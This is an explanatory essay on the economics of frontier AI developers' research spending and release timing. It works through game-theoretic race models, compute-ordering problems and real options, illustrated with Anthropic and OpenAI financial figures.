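# How much to spend and when to release: two strategic decisions of companies building general-purpose AI

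## The two decisions and the basic concepts

General-purpose AI means models that can do many kinds of work, such as writing, programming and research. A handful of companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, spend billions of dollars a year building these models and then sell access to them. Each company must repeatedly decide how much to spend on research and development and when to release what it has built. Economists call both decisions strategic because the best choice for one company depends on what its rivals do.

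Suppose there are two developers, Alder and Birch. Every January, each sets a research budget of either $10 billion or $20 billion to pay for staff, data and compute (chips, data centres and electricity). Each also decides whether to release the model it is working on now or in a year, when the model will be better. A bigger budget improves a developer's chance of reaching the next big advance first. An earlier release wins customers before the rival can, but with a worse model. Two firms with two options for each decision are enough to show how the reasoning works, although real developers have more rivals and far more options, and their sales help pay for their research, which links the two decisions.

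### What the developers are racing towards

Economic models of this industry include little detail about the technology. Most treat "artificial general intelligence", or AGI, as a threshold with a prize, which is the extra profit a firm expects from reaching it first. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026), firms divide scarce resources between speed and safety, and speed raises the chance of reaching AGI first. UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* describes AGI in that model as AI that matches or outperforms people across a broad range of mental work. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) treats AGI as an asset whose market value fluctuates and which developers try to capture by deploying first.

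*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) measures capability on a scale from 0, a model that automates machine-learning engineering, to 1, a model that surpasses human scientists in every domain. One developer wins the prize, but arriving first doesn't guarantee it because customers can switch to a later model. A developer with a one-year lead over two evenly matched rivals has a 55 percent chance of winning, compared with one third if all three are level.

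Some economic models of AI competition have no threshold at which one developer wins for good. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), a developer's profit rises smoothly with its own capability and falls with its rival's, so a lead is always worth something. This looks closer to a business that sells one generation of AI models after another. A threshold fits better if some future advance would lock in leadership, and nobody knows whether one will. The choice between these assumptions matters for spending, because a large final prize can justify outlays that ordinary sales would not.

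### Three uses of the same chips

*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) describes three ways a developer uses its compute. Serving customers, or inference, means running finished models to handle customers' requests, from simple questions to programming jobs. Capability research means creating more powerful models, including experimenting with new techniques. Safety research tries to reduce the harm that models might do. A chip busy with one of these is unavailable for the other two, so a developer that wants a larger share for safety has to take it from customers or from capability research.

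In Gan's reference case, a hypothetical company devotes 50 percent of its compute to capability research, 5 percent to safety research and 45 percent to serving customers. If its compute were worth $20 billion, those shares would be $10 billion, $1 billion and $9 billion. Capability and safety research both count as research spending here, and inference does not. Gan calculates from one frontier developer's 2026 accounts that at least 73 percent of its compute spending went to uses other than serving paying customers, compared with 55 percent in the reference case.

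Compute may not move between uses as easily as the arithmetic suggests. In a filing that Gan quotes, Anthropic calls its compute "a single, fungible pool", but it also warns that it might end up with leased or dedicated infrastructure that suits its needs poorly. This could happen to machines built for training once there is less training to do. The boundary between the two kinds of research is also blurry. Safety work can make a model more capable, so outsiders would struggle to check a promise to devote a certain share of compute to safety. Developers have made such promises. In 2023 OpenAI pledged 20 percent of the compute it had secured by then, over four years, to the problem of keeping superintelligent AI aligned with human intentions.

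### Stages of release

"Release date" is also an imprecise term, because a model can become available in stages. A new model normally starts in internal use, when only the developer's own staff and systems can use it. A limited release gives it to selected outside users, and a public release gives it to anyone. According to *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025), Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 all appear to have gone through internal use first, and a company may keep a model internal for its whole lifetime.

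Limited release can be a safety measure. Anthropic used Claude Mythos Preview, a model with advanced abilities relevant to cyberattacks, internally for at least six weeks before announcing it. *The Oracle's Gambit* (2026) analyses the model's release as a choice between giving the newest model to everybody, including attackers, and giving it only to defenders for a while, which leaves attackers one generation behind.

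The stages matter to the economics because a model's benefits start at different times. Revenue from customers begins with release, but a model can help with the developer's own research as soon as staff can use it. In the part of *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* on hidden models, Fudenberg and Koh assume that an internal capability produces neither profit nor danger until the firm deploys it. This assumption keeps the mathematics manageable, but it leaves out much of the reason a company might want to keep a strong model to itself. For Alder and Birch, the release date is the date of public release.

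### Discounting and the hazard rate

Both decisions trade money now against money later, which economists compare by discounting. At a discount rate of 10 percent a year, $110 in a year's time is worth $100 today. If Alder's improved model would bring in $15.4 billion in a year's time, that is worth $14 billion today. The discount rate greatly affects how costly waiting looks. Gan's developers are fairly patient and discount at only 0.25 percent a month, or about 3 percent a year.

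A hazard rate is the chance per unit of time that an event happens, given that it has not happened yet. The event may be a breakthrough, a rival's release or a disaster. With a hazard of 1 percent a month, the chance of a year passing without the event is 0.99 to the twelfth power, or about 89 percent, so the chance that it happens is about 11 percent. This is slightly less than the 12 percent you get by adding the monthly rates, because the later months only count if nothing happened in the earlier ones. The gap is much larger at higher rates. A hazard of 10 percent a month gives about a 72 percent chance over a year, while addition would give 120 percent.

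Continuous-time models add up the hazard over the whole period to get a cumulative hazard *H*. The probability of the event is then 1 − e^(−*H*), so a cumulative hazard of 0.12 gives 11 percent and one of 1.39 gives 75 percent.

A hazard that would end the business works like extra discounting. Suppose Alder expects $100 in a year, discounts at 10 percent, and faces a 1 percent chance each month of losing everything. The $100 is then worth about $81 today, instead of $91 without that risk. So a firm that expects disaster regardless of what it does has less reason to wait for future profits.

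### Best responses and Nash equilibrium

Suppose Alder and Birch now choose their research budgets, the prize is worth $90 billion in today's money, and each developer's chance of winning it equals its share of their combined research spending. The table shows each developer's expected profit after research costs, in billions of dollars, with Alder's first.

| | Birch spends 10 | Birch spends 20 |
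|---|---|---|
| **Alder spends 10** | 35, 35 | 20, 40 |
| **Alder spends 20** | 40, 20 | 25, 25 |

A firm's best response is the choice that pays it most, given what the other firm does. If Birch spends $10 billion, Alder's best response is to spend $20 billion, because it then ends up with $40 billion instead of $35 billion. If Birch spends $20 billion, Alder's best response is still to spend $20 billion, because it then ends up with $25 billion instead of $20 billion. Birch's payoffs are the same, so both firms spend $20 billion. Economists call this a Nash equilibrium because neither firm can gain by changing only its own choice. Each ends up with $25 billion, though each would have had $35 billion if both had spent $10 billion.

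Developers can fall into the same trap when choosing release dates. Suppose a developer with the whole market to itself would earn $12 billion by releasing now and, as above, $14 billion in today's money by waiting a year, so it would wait. Now suppose there are two developers, Alder and Birch. The first to release takes 70 percent of the market and the second takes 30 percent, or they split it evenly if they release together. If both wait, each earns $7 billion. But if Birch waits, Alder can earn $8.4 billion (70 percent of $12 billion) by releasing now. If Birch releases now, Alder earns $6 billion by releasing now too, but only $4.2 billion (30 percent of $14 billion) by waiting. Alder does better by releasing now in either case, and so does Birch, so both release now and earn $6 billion each. This is preemption, which means acting earlier than one would alone so that a rival does not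 act first. Qi (2026), in *Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems*, uses the same kind of rule for market shares, but lets quality improve continuously and lets the firms choose any date.

Rivalry doesn't always end this way. In the spending example, doubling the budget costs $10 billion and adds one sixth to the probability of winning, so it is worthwhile only if the prize exceeds $60 billion. Below that, both developers stay at $10 billion. In the release example, both wait if releasing first secures only 55 percent of the market. At 58 percent there are two equilibria, one where both wait and one where both release now, and the outcome depends on what each developer expects the other to do. Much of the disagreement over AI races is about which of these cases resembles the real industry.

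### Externalities, and the best outcome for whom

When Alder raises its budget from $10 billion to $20 billion and Birch's stays the same, Alder gains $5 billion and Birch loses $15 billion. Birch's loss is an externality, an effect on others that the decision-maker does not pay for. Economists call this kind business stealing, because the extra spending only shifts the odds of winning a prize that somebody would have won anyway. Alder can also impose risk on Birch. If Alder's haste adds a 1 percent chance of a disaster that would wipe out both companies, each worth $200 billion, the expected loss is $4 billion, and Alder bears half of it.

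Because of externalities, the best budget differs between parties. Each firm's optimum is its best response to the other's budget. When both firms choose their best responses, the equilibrium is $20 billion each. The industry's optimum is the pair of budgets with the highest joint profit. That pair is $10 billion each, which gives a joint profit of $70 billion, compared with $50 billion in equilibrium.

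Society's optimum also includes gains and losses to everyone outside the industry, and it may lie on either side of the industry's optimum. Suppose that when both developers spend $20 billion, the new capability arrives sooner and customers gain $40 billion beyond what they pay for it. The total is $90 billion, and society is better off with the high budgets that the developers would jointly like to avoid. Now suppose the earlier arrival also causes $30 billion of expected harm to bystanders. The total drops to $60 billion, and society is better off with the low budgets.

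The industry's optimum is easy to confuse with society's in this literature. Gan compares racing with a common rule, a single limit on research that binds every developer, and picks the limit that maximises the developers' joint payoff. Gan states that this is not a social optimum, since it leaves out customers' gains and any losses outside the companies. Qi's benchmark is a social planner who counts harm to society, and competing firms release earlier than that planner would.

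These models mostly assume that a developer cares only about its profits. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), however, describes a public benefit corporation, which must balance its stockholders' financial interests against the interests of the people its conduct affects and a stated public purpose. How much that changes behaviour is an empirical question, but Fudenberg and Koh note that, in theory, firms that took some of society's losses into account would find it easier to hold back.

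### Where the models come from

Most of the mathematics predates the AI industry by decades. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) trace its history back to models of patent races, in which firms compete to invent something first. In the models of Loury (1979), Lee and Wilde (1980), and Dasgupta and Stiglitz (1980), each firm makes a single investment choice. From 1983 on, Fudenberg and several co-authors, and then Harris and Vickers, let firms watch each other's progress and respond to it, so a firm that was behind could leap ahead or become discouraged. The mathematics of the release decision comes from a separate line of work on timing games, in which players choose when to act. Qi adapts Fudenberg and Tirole's 1985 paper on preemption to AI.

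Formal models of AI races date from 2016, when Armstrong and colleagues asked how much safety developers would sacrifice for speed in a one-off choice. In *The Race for an Artificial General Intelligence* (2018), Naudé and Dimitri modelled a winner-takes-all contest in which losers also pay for their research, and found that only the most competitive teams would take part. Several new models appeared within a year, starting in December 2025. Some extend the older patent-race theory by adding a disaster that ends every firm's profits. Others concentrate on release, including *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026), where developers release one model after another and the leader keeps changing. This newer work is much less settled than patent-race theory. Qi labels the release paper "preliminary and incomplete", and Gan's figures for catastrophe rest on judgments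 taken from a worked example, so the direction of an effect in these models is more reliable than its size.

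## What research money buys and how one developer sets its budget

Compute is usually the biggest item in a developer's research budget. Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on the industry, broke down the operating costs of Anthropic and two smaller Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai. The figures for MiniMax and Z.ai come from documents they published when they listed their shares in January 2026. Anthropic's figures come from press reports and don't separate staff costs from other costs.

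| Share of operating costs | Anthropic, 2025 | MiniMax, Jan–Sept 2025 | Z.ai, Jan–June 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research compute | 42% | 45% | 59% |
| Inference | 28% | 12% | 3% |
| Staff | 30% (with other costs) | 15% | 23% |
| Other | included above | 27% | 15% |

Some of the staff sell or run products, so the table doesn't give total research spending. Anthropic's column is also rough because it is based on an assumed 2025 loss of $5.2 billion before items such as depreciation, whereas Almazora (2026), in *Anthropic's landmark IPO filing shows 12-fold revenue jump, $518B compute bill*, reports an operating loss of more than $8 billion. Still, all three companies appear to have spent more on research compute than on serving customers.

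### What happens before the final training run

The final training run produces the released model, but most research compute goes to other work. Researchers run experiments, many of them small, to find out which techniques are worth using in a big model. They use existing models to write synthetic training data for new ones, such as worked solutions to mathematics problems. They also train whole models that the company never releases.

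In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) estimate that final training runs made up about 10 percent of OpenAI's R&D compute spending in 2024, or roughly $500 million out of $5 billion. They put the share at 23 percent of $141 million for MiniMax and 12 percent of $216 million for Z.ai, each over 12 months ending in 2025. Total R&D compute therefore cost between four and ten times as much as the final runs.

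The two Chinese companies disclosed their total spending on research compute but not the cost of each final run. Denain and Wu estimated that cost from the number of calculations it takes to train each model:

cost = calculations ÷ (chip's peak speed per second × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

Utilisation is the fraction of its peak speed that a chip achieves in practice. At 25 percent utilisation, a run of 3 × 10^24 calculations on chips with a peak speed of 9.89 × 10^14 calculations per second needs about 3.4 million chip-hours. At $2 per chip-hour, it costs $6.7 million. But Denain and Wu allow for utilisation of 15 to 35 percent and prices of $1.50 to $3, so the same run could cost from $3.6 million to $17 million. They ran 50,000 simulations with different combinations to see how much this uncertainty affects the shares.

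MiniMax's share depends heavily on one video model, Hailuo 02, whose training could have cost anything from $5 million to $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, the share falls to about 12 percent, but that is too low because the total still includes research on Hailuo. Chips are also idle more often during experiments than during final runs, so the final runs' share of the calculations is probably higher than their share of the money. Three companies are too few to show whether followers can skip many of the experiments by copying the leaders. But unless the leading developers have changed how they work since 2024, they use most of their research compute to find out what to build.

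### The accounts of Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic published its accounts in October 2026, when it applied to sell shares to the public, and added third-quarter figures in November. The table below shows its unaudited 2026 results in billions of dollars. Revenue and operating results come from *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026), and compute costs come from the research firm Sacra. The first-quarter figures are the half-year totals minus the second-quarter figures.

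| | Q1 2026 | Q2 2026 | Q3 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 4.7 | 11.6 | 17.0 |
| Compute and infrastructure | 3.4 | 5.6 | 9.9 |
| Operating profit | −1.7 | 1.0 | −0.6 |
| Revenue per dollar of compute | 1.40 | 2.08 | 1.72 |

Anthropic spent $2.4 billion on serving customers and $9.7 billion on research in the first half of the year, according to Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*. Research made up about 57 percent of all operating costs. Kahn describes the $9.7 billion as computing and infrastructure costs, but Anthropic's entire compute bill for those six months was $8.9 billion, so the research figure probably includes researchers' pay. If all the compute that didn't serve customers went to research, research compute cost about $6.5 billion, which leaves about $3.2 billion for staff and other research costs.

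Anthropic blames its third-quarter loss mainly on $5.0 billion of compute under short-term contracts, which cost much more than multi-year contracts, and on a $2.0 billion non-cash charge for matching donations.

The journalist Ed Zitron made OpenAI's audited accounts for 2025 public, and the *Financial Times* verified them. According to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, they show revenue of $13.07 billion, costs of $34 billion and an operating loss of $20.92 billion. Nearly half of the costs went to Microsoft, OpenAI's largest compute supplier. Anthropic had similar costs in the first nine months of 2026, at $34.5 billion, but much higher revenue, at $33.2 billion. The most recent figure for OpenAI is revenue of about $5.7 billion in the first quarter of 2026, which the newsletter Augment Pulse takes from *The Information*.

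In *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Josh You estimates that OpenAI's compute spending triples each year. Anthropic's has risen from $433 million in all of 2023 to nearly $10 billion in a single quarter.

### What more compute adds

How much a developer should spend on research depends on what an extra dollar adds. Economists measure this with an elasticity, which here is the percentage by which the pace of progress rises when research compute rises by 1 percent. If the elasticity is one half, the pace is proportional to the square root of compute, so quadrupling compute doubles the pace, whether spending rises from $5 billion to $20 billion or from $20 billion to $80 billion.

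The elasticity also determines the best budget. Suppose a research budget of *C* brings gains worth *kC*^ε in today's money, where ε is the elasticity and *k* measures how valuable progress is. The developer should keep spending until the last dollar adds one dollar of gains. This happens when *C* = ε × *kC*^ε, so the best budget is a fraction of the gains equal to the elasticity.

Suppose Alder has no rival, the elasticity is one half and its gains are 8√*C* billion dollars. Its best budget is $16 billion, which brings gains of $32 billion and a profit of $16 billion. Doubling the budget to $32 billion would raise the gains to only $45 billion and cut the profit to $13 billion. If progress became 25 percent more valuable, so that the gains were 10√*C*, the best budget would rise by 56 percent, to $25 billion. So moderate disagreements about what AI will be worth can justify very different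 budgets.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, described diminishing returns slightly differently in a February 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*. Amodei assumes that each doubling of compute improves a model by about the same amount. If a developer with $100 billion of compute raised the research share from $50 billion to $70 billion, it would have 1.4 times as much research compute, or about half a doubling. The extra $20 billion might do more good serving customers or paying engineers. Amodei concludes that a developer should devote well above 5 percent and well below 95 percent of its compute to research.

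AI that does research could raise these returns. Returns diminish partly because compute grows faster than the number of people who can design experiments and interpret the results. Suppose the pace of progress is the square root of the product of experimental compute and research labour. Quadrupling compute with the same staff doubles the pace. But if AI models do the research, compute supplies the labour too. Quadrupling both quadruples the pace, so the elasticity rises from one half to one. The budget formula then sets no limit, and the developer spends until it runs out of chips or money. The returns could rise further if each new model is a better researcher than the last.

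In the November amendment, Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" its own definition of dramatically accelerated progress due to AI. After a close reading of the October version, Mowshowitz (2026) concludes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that using AI to improve AI is the company's core business plan. But AI systems that do research would still need compute for their experiments. If compute is the main bottleneck, a lab could add a huge number of these systems and still speed up only moderately.

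### Ordering compute before demand is known

Even a developer that knew its returns to research would have trouble setting a budget, because it must order compute one or two years before it knows how much customers will want. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Anthropic had signed $417 billion of compute deals that start in 2026 or 2027 and last between one and 20 years. Further deals, worth $125 billion to $150 billion, start between 2028 and 2031.

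By November 10 Anthropic's purchase and lease obligations, mostly for compute, had reached $900.9 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic's $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). Of that, $70.7 billion is due in the 12 months after September 2026. At its third-quarter rate, the company would bring in $67.8 billion over those 12 months, so it needs to keep growing to cover these bills. Much of its revenue comes from customers who can cut their usage or leave with little or no notice.

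Operations researchers call this the newsvendor problem, after a seller who has to order newspapers in the morning without knowing how many people will want one. Suppose a unit of compute costs *c*, and earns *r* if customers use it and nothing if they don't. A developer has ordered *Q* units and is considering one more. It pays *c* whatever happens but earns *r* only if demand *D* turns out to be greater than *Q*. The extra unit is worth ordering if *r* × P(*D* > *Q*) is greater than *c*, so the developer should keep ordering until

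P(*D* > *Q*) = *c* / *r*.

The developer should buy capacity until the chance that demand exceeds it equals unit cost divided by unit revenue. If a unit costs 1 and earns 4, the developer should buy enough to reduce its chance of running short to 25 percent. If a unit earns only 1.25, the developer should stop buying when that chance is 80 percent.

Now suppose that a unit costs Alder 1 and earns 2, and that demand will be either 50 or 100 units with equal odds. Alder's profits are:

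| | Weak demand (50) | Strong demand (100) | Expected profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Order 50** | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| **Order 100** | 0 | 100 | 50 |

If Alder orders 50, it sells everything for 100 and makes a profit of 50 whether demand is strong or weak. If it orders 100, it spends 100 and takes in 200 if demand is strong, but only breaks even if demand is weak. Both orders have the same expected profit, 50, because the chance that demand exceeds 50 is one half, which equals the ratio of cost to revenue. If the chance of strong demand rose to 60 percent, the larger order would be better, with an expected profit of 60.

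The two orders are still different for a company that has to pay for research. Suppose research costs another 30 for the year. Alder can pay for it out of profits with the smaller order, whether demand is weak or strong, but with the larger order it has no profit in the weak case and must take the 30 from its reserves. If it has no reserves, it must raise the money just after its sales have disappointed investors. If raising it costs an extra 20 percent, or 6, the larger order's expected profit drops from 50 to 47. If nobody will provide the money, Alder has to cut its research or close.

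So two developers with identical forecasts may sensibly order different amounts if one has more cash. Anthropic had $146.6 billion available at the end of September, including an unused credit line, according to *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026). That is about twice what it must pay over the following 12 months, but less than a third of the $451.6 billion it expects to incur before the end of 2030.

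### Amodei's argument for caution and the case for buying more

Amodei puts the chance that AI will amount to a "country of geniuses in a data center" within ten years at 90 percent, and he suspects it will take only a few. Patel asked why, in that case, Anthropic wasn't buying far more compute. Amodei answered that a company has to be right about the date as well as the technology. If Anthropic ordered $10 trillion of compute starting in mid-2027, and AI reached that level in mid-2028, the company would go bankrupt. He added that nobody could produce that much compute anyway.

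Fast growth makes timing errors much more expensive. By Amodei's account, Anthropic's revenue had grown about tenfold a year for three years. A company that plans for tenfold growth and gets it a year late has a tenth of the revenue it was counting on. With 20 percent growth, the same delay would leave it with 83 percent. A mature business can usually survive the smaller shortfall, but an AI developer that had ordered compute for the full tenfold increase could not survive the larger one.

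Amodei's account of how developers become profitable follows from the same problem. In his simplified example, a company spends $100 billion a year on compute, half for serving customers and half for research. The half for customers supports $150 billion of revenue, so the company makes a $50 billion profit. But the company chooses only how much to spend on compute in total, and demand then determines how much of that is left for research.

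In the same example, a wrong forecast changes both profit and the compute left for research. If customers need only $30 billion of compute, revenue is $90 billion and the company loses $10 billion, but it has $70 billion of compute for research. If they need $70 billion, revenue is $210 billion and profit is $110 billion, but only $30 billion of compute is left for research. On this view, a profitable year may just mean that the company ordered too little compute.

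Amodei also explains why a developer can lose money even though each of its models is profitable. Suppose a model costs $1 billion to train, then brings in $4 billion the next year and costs $1 billion to run. Over its lifetime it makes a profit of $2 billion. But if the company also spends $10 billion training the next model that year, it loses $7 billion for the year. Amodei expects the profits to show once training costs stop rising so steeply. He thinks high costs of entry will leave only three or four firms, as in cloud computing, so competition won't push margins to zero.

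Patel replied that training the next model is part of the cost of staying in business, since a developer that stopped would keep its margins for only perhaps two months. I think his point holds until the growth in training costs slows, and that until then we can infer little about the company's prospects from the profit on an individual model.

Patel's case for buying more compute starts from human wages, which total about $50 trillion a year. If compute could run genius-level AI workers, it would be worth buying even if established companies were slow to hire them, because the AI workers could start their own companies or do AI research. Patel also pointed out that holding back is riskier if a competitor is buying $1 trillion of compute a year.

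Much of this disagreement is about what compute is worth when customers don't need it. The ordering rule above assumes that it is worth nothing. If an unused unit is instead worth *v* to the developer's research, the rule becomes

P(*D* > *Q*) = (*c* − *v*) / (*r* − *v*).

In Alder's case, if an unused unit is worth 0.5, the right-hand side falls from one half to one third. The chance of strong demand is one half, so Alder should now order 100, and the expected value of that order rises from 50 to 62.5. If an unused unit is worth as much as it costs, Alder has no reason to stop ordering. Patel is in effect claiming that *v* is close to *c* or above it. Amodei thinks *v* is lower because research has diminishing returns and may take years to bring in the cash that suppliers want. Amodei's reply is convincing for orders big enough to bankrupt the company. For smaller orders, reserves can cover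 a bad year, and Patel is right that the spare compute wouldn't go to waste.

They could also disagree about *r*. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic earned $6.80 for each dollar it spent on serving customers. At that ratio, it should order enough compute to reduce its chance of running short to 15 percent. In the second quarter, it earned about $2 for each dollar it spent on all compute, including research. At that ratio, the chance should be about 50 percent. The higher ratio is the better guide to a single extra order, because serving one more customer doesn't require more research. But it is an average, and the extra capacity might earn less if the company has to cut prices to fill it.

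Anthropic ended up short of compute. Its run-rate revenue, meaning recent revenue scaled up to a full year, rose from $14 billion in February to more than $47 billion in May, and by the third quarter it was buying the expensive short-term compute. A larger order would have paid off, but the original one may still have been reasonable, because nobody knew how fast demand would grow.

Running short also cost less than the simple rule implies, because Anthropic could still buy compute late at a higher price. If the late price is *s*, and *s* is below *r*, a unit ordered early saves *s* when demand is strong, so the threshold becomes *c*/*s*. Suppose Alder can buy late at 1.5. The threshold is then two thirds, and Alder should order only 50 in advance. If demand is strong, it buys another 50 late and makes a profit of 75, so its expected profit is 62.5, compared with 50 if it orders 100 in advance.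 Buying late only works if someone has spare compute, and in a boom every developer will want it at the same time.

### When waiting is worth more than investing

A developer that orders less now and pays more later is paying to wait for information. Economists study such choices as real options. An opportunity to invest resembles a financial option, which gives its owner the right, but not the obligation, to buy something at a set price. Waiting has value when the investment is hard to reverse and the investor will learn something useful in the meantime.

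Suppose Alder can put $10 billion into a project that will turn out to be worth either $18 billion or $6 billion, with equal odds. If it invests now, it expects to gain $2 billion. If it waits a year and learns the project's value, it invests only if that value is $18 billion, which gives it a 50 percent chance of gaining $8 billion. At a discount rate of 10 percent, that chance is worth about $3.6 billion today. Alder should therefore wait, even though investing now would be profitable on average.

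More uncertainty makes waiting more attractive. If the project were worth either $22 billion or $2 billion, investing now would still gain $2 billion on average, but waiting would be worth $5.5 billion. But in the original example, Alder should invest now if a year's delay would cut the project's value in the good case by more than $3.6 billion.

Waiting also doesn't help if the only way to get the information is to do the research. In that case it makes sense to invest in stages. Suppose Alder could spend $1 billion on experiments that show immediately whether the project is worth $18 billion or $6 billion. It would expect to gain $3 billion after paying for the experiments, which is better than committing the $10 billion without running them. This may partly explain why developers spend so much on experiments before a final training run.

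*Breakthroughs, Backlashes and Artificial General Intelligence* (Gries and Naudé, 2022) applies real options to a firm trying to build AGI. The firm spends a constant amount on research each year, and at any time it can launch its product, continue its research or give up. The profit it could earn by launching jumps after a breakthrough and drops after a backlash, such as new regulation or a technical dead end. Profits can still jump or drop after the launch.

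The firm should launch when the expected value of its future profits reaches β/(β − 1) times its accumulated research costs, including interest, where β is a number above one that depends on how the potential profit moves. Suppose research costs $1 billion a year and the interest rate is 5 percent. After ten years the accumulated cost is about $13 billion. If β is 2, the firm should launch only once its future profits are worth $26 billion. The threshold would be $13 billion under a simple comparison of costs and benefits, and the difference is the value of keeping the option to wait.

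How long the firm waits to launch depends on the balance between breakthroughs and backlashes. If they are equally frequent and large, potential profit has no upward trend and the expected wait is infinite. Making both more frequent has no clear effect on the wait in general, but it can bring the launch forward if breakthroughs outweigh backlashes by enough. Better prospects after launch can also lead the firm to release an early prototype, even one with safety risks.

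Gries and Naudé conclude that AGI will be too slow and expensive for most private firms to develop, which leaves governments and a few giants such as Google or Alibaba. They don't estimate the costs or the size of the jumps, so their conclusion is more of a judgment than a result. It has partly held up, since few companies can afford frontier research, but OpenAI and Anthropic joined the giants by selling early models and raising money from investors. The firm in the model, by contrast, has no sales until it launches its AGI. By Mowshowitz's count, Anthropic has raised $141 billion and still has $131 billion of it.

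The launch rule is also flawed because it makes the firm wait longer the more it has already spent, even though that money is gone whether or not the firm launches. Competitors appear only as another source of random shocks, so the firm never has to worry that a rival will respond to its delay by launching first.

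## How rivals change the amount spent

A developer with a rival may lose the prize altogether if it delays its research, whereas a developer without one would only get it later. This risk makes speed more valuable, so rivals usually spend more than a single firm would. Whether they spend too much depends on who else gains or loses from the extra speed.

### A basic race

Suppose two firms, Alder and Birch, compete for a $10 billion prize that goes entirely to the first to succeed. Each chooses a yearly rate of research spending and maintains it until one of them succeeds. A hazard rate of success of *h* costs a firm *h*² billion dollars a year, so a hazard rate of 1 costs $1 billion a year and a hazard rate of 2 costs $4 billion. The discount rate is 0.1 a year.

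If Alder's hazard is *h* and Birch's is *k*, Alder's expected profit in billions of dollars is

*V* = (10*h* − *h*²) / (0.1 + *h* + *k*).

The numerator is Alder's expected gain per year while the race lasts, which is its annual chance of winning times the prize, minus its spending. If the race went on forever, dividing this by the discount rate of 0.1 would give its value today. But the race ends when either firm succeeds, which has the same effect as extra discounting, so the denominator adds both firms' hazard rates to the discount rate.

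Alder chooses the *h* that makes *V* largest. Setting the derivative to zero gives the first-order condition:

(10 − 2*h*)(0.1 + *h* + *k*) = 10*h* − *h*².

Dividing both sides by (0.1 + *h* + *k*) turns the right-hand side into *V*, which leaves

2*h* = 10 − *V*.

The left-hand side is the cost of a little more speed. The right-hand side is Alder's gain at the moment it succeeds, which is the prize minus *V*, the value of its place in the race. *Dynamic R&D Competition* (Grossman and Shapiro, 1985) derives the same condition for any research cost with diminishing returns. If Birch speeds up, Alder's place in the race loses value, so Alder gains more from succeeding immediately and spends more too. Birch then responds by spending more as well.

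With no rival, *k* is zero and the condition becomes *h*² + 0.2*h* − 1 = 0. With two identical rivals, *k* equals *h* and it becomes 3*h*² − 9.8*h* − 1 = 0. Two cooperating firms would maximise their joint profit, (20*h* − 2*h*²) / (0.1 + 2*h*), which gives *h*² + 0.1*h* − 0.5 = 0. The table shows the solutions.

| | Hazard per firm | Yearly spending per firm | Average time to success | Joint value |
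|---|---|---|---|---|
| **One firm** | 0.90 | $0.82 billion | 13 months | $8.2 billion |
| **Two rivals** | 3.37 | $11.3 billion | 8 weeks | $6.5 billion |
| **Two cooperating firms** | 0.66 | $0.43 billion | 9 months | $8.7 billion |

Each rival spends at a rate of $11.3 billion a year to win $10 billion, but expects to spend only about $1.7 billion in all because the race lasts eight weeks on average. The two cooperating firms together spend about as much as the single firm, but they succeed four months sooner because research has diminishing returns.

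The rivals spend so much more than the cooperating firms because each ignores the other's loss. When Alder wins, Birch loses a place in the race worth $3.3 billion. Alder compares the $10 billion prize only with its own place, also worth $3.3 billion, and counts a gain of $6.7 billion. If the firms cooperated, they would compare the prize with their joint value of $8.7 billion and count a gain of only $1.3 billion. Racing brings the discovery forward by about seven months, which raises the prize's value today by about $0.6 billion, but it adds $2.7 billion to the firms' costs.

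The size of the prize also matters much more in a race. If the prize doubles to $20 billion, a firm with no rival roughly doubles its spending, to $1.7 billion a year, while each of two rivals roughly quadruples its spending, to $45 billion a year. So a developer that suddenly becomes more optimistic about AGI may have good reason to raise its budget sharply, even if its technology has not improved.

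### Paying once or paying until someone wins

The example uses the payoff from Lee and Wilde (1980), in *Market Structure and Innovation*, where firms pay for research until the race ends. A year earlier, Loury (1979), in *Market Structure and Innovation*, had assumed that each firm pays once, at the start. In that case Alder's expected profit is

*V* = 10*h* / (0.1 + *h* + *k*) − *h*²,

where *h*² is now a single payment. The first-order condition is

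2*h* = 10(0.1 + *k*) / (0.1 + *h* + *k*)².

This small change reverses the effect of extra competitors. The next table applies both versions to the same prize, discount rate and square-root rule. The amounts in the two columns can't be compared directly, because one column shows a single payment and the other shows a yearly rate.

| Number of firms | One-off spending per firm | Yearly spending per firm until someone wins |
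|---|---|---|
| **1** | $0.53 billion | $0.82 billion |
| **2** | $1.25 billion | $11.3 billion |
| **3** | $1.09 billion | $16.1 billion |
| **4** | $0.92 billion | $18.4 billion |

Loury proved that once there are at least two identical firms, each one spends less as more firms enter. Each firm pays upfront and gets nothing back if a rival wins first, so extra rivals reduce what a given payment is likely to earn. In Lee and Wilde's version, a firm pays as it goes and stops paying when a rival wins. More rivals are likely to make the race shorter, which lowers the total cost of working fast, so each firm spends more as more firms enter.

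Both versions apply to AI developers to some extent. Salaries and short-term compute are close to Lee and Wilde's continuing costs, because a developer can cut them soon after losing the race. A 20-year compute contract is closer to Loury's single payment, although a developer that lost might still use the chips to serve customers. So an extra competitor could raise or lower an existing developer's budget. In both versions, an extra firm still makes the discovery come sooner, even when each firm spends less.

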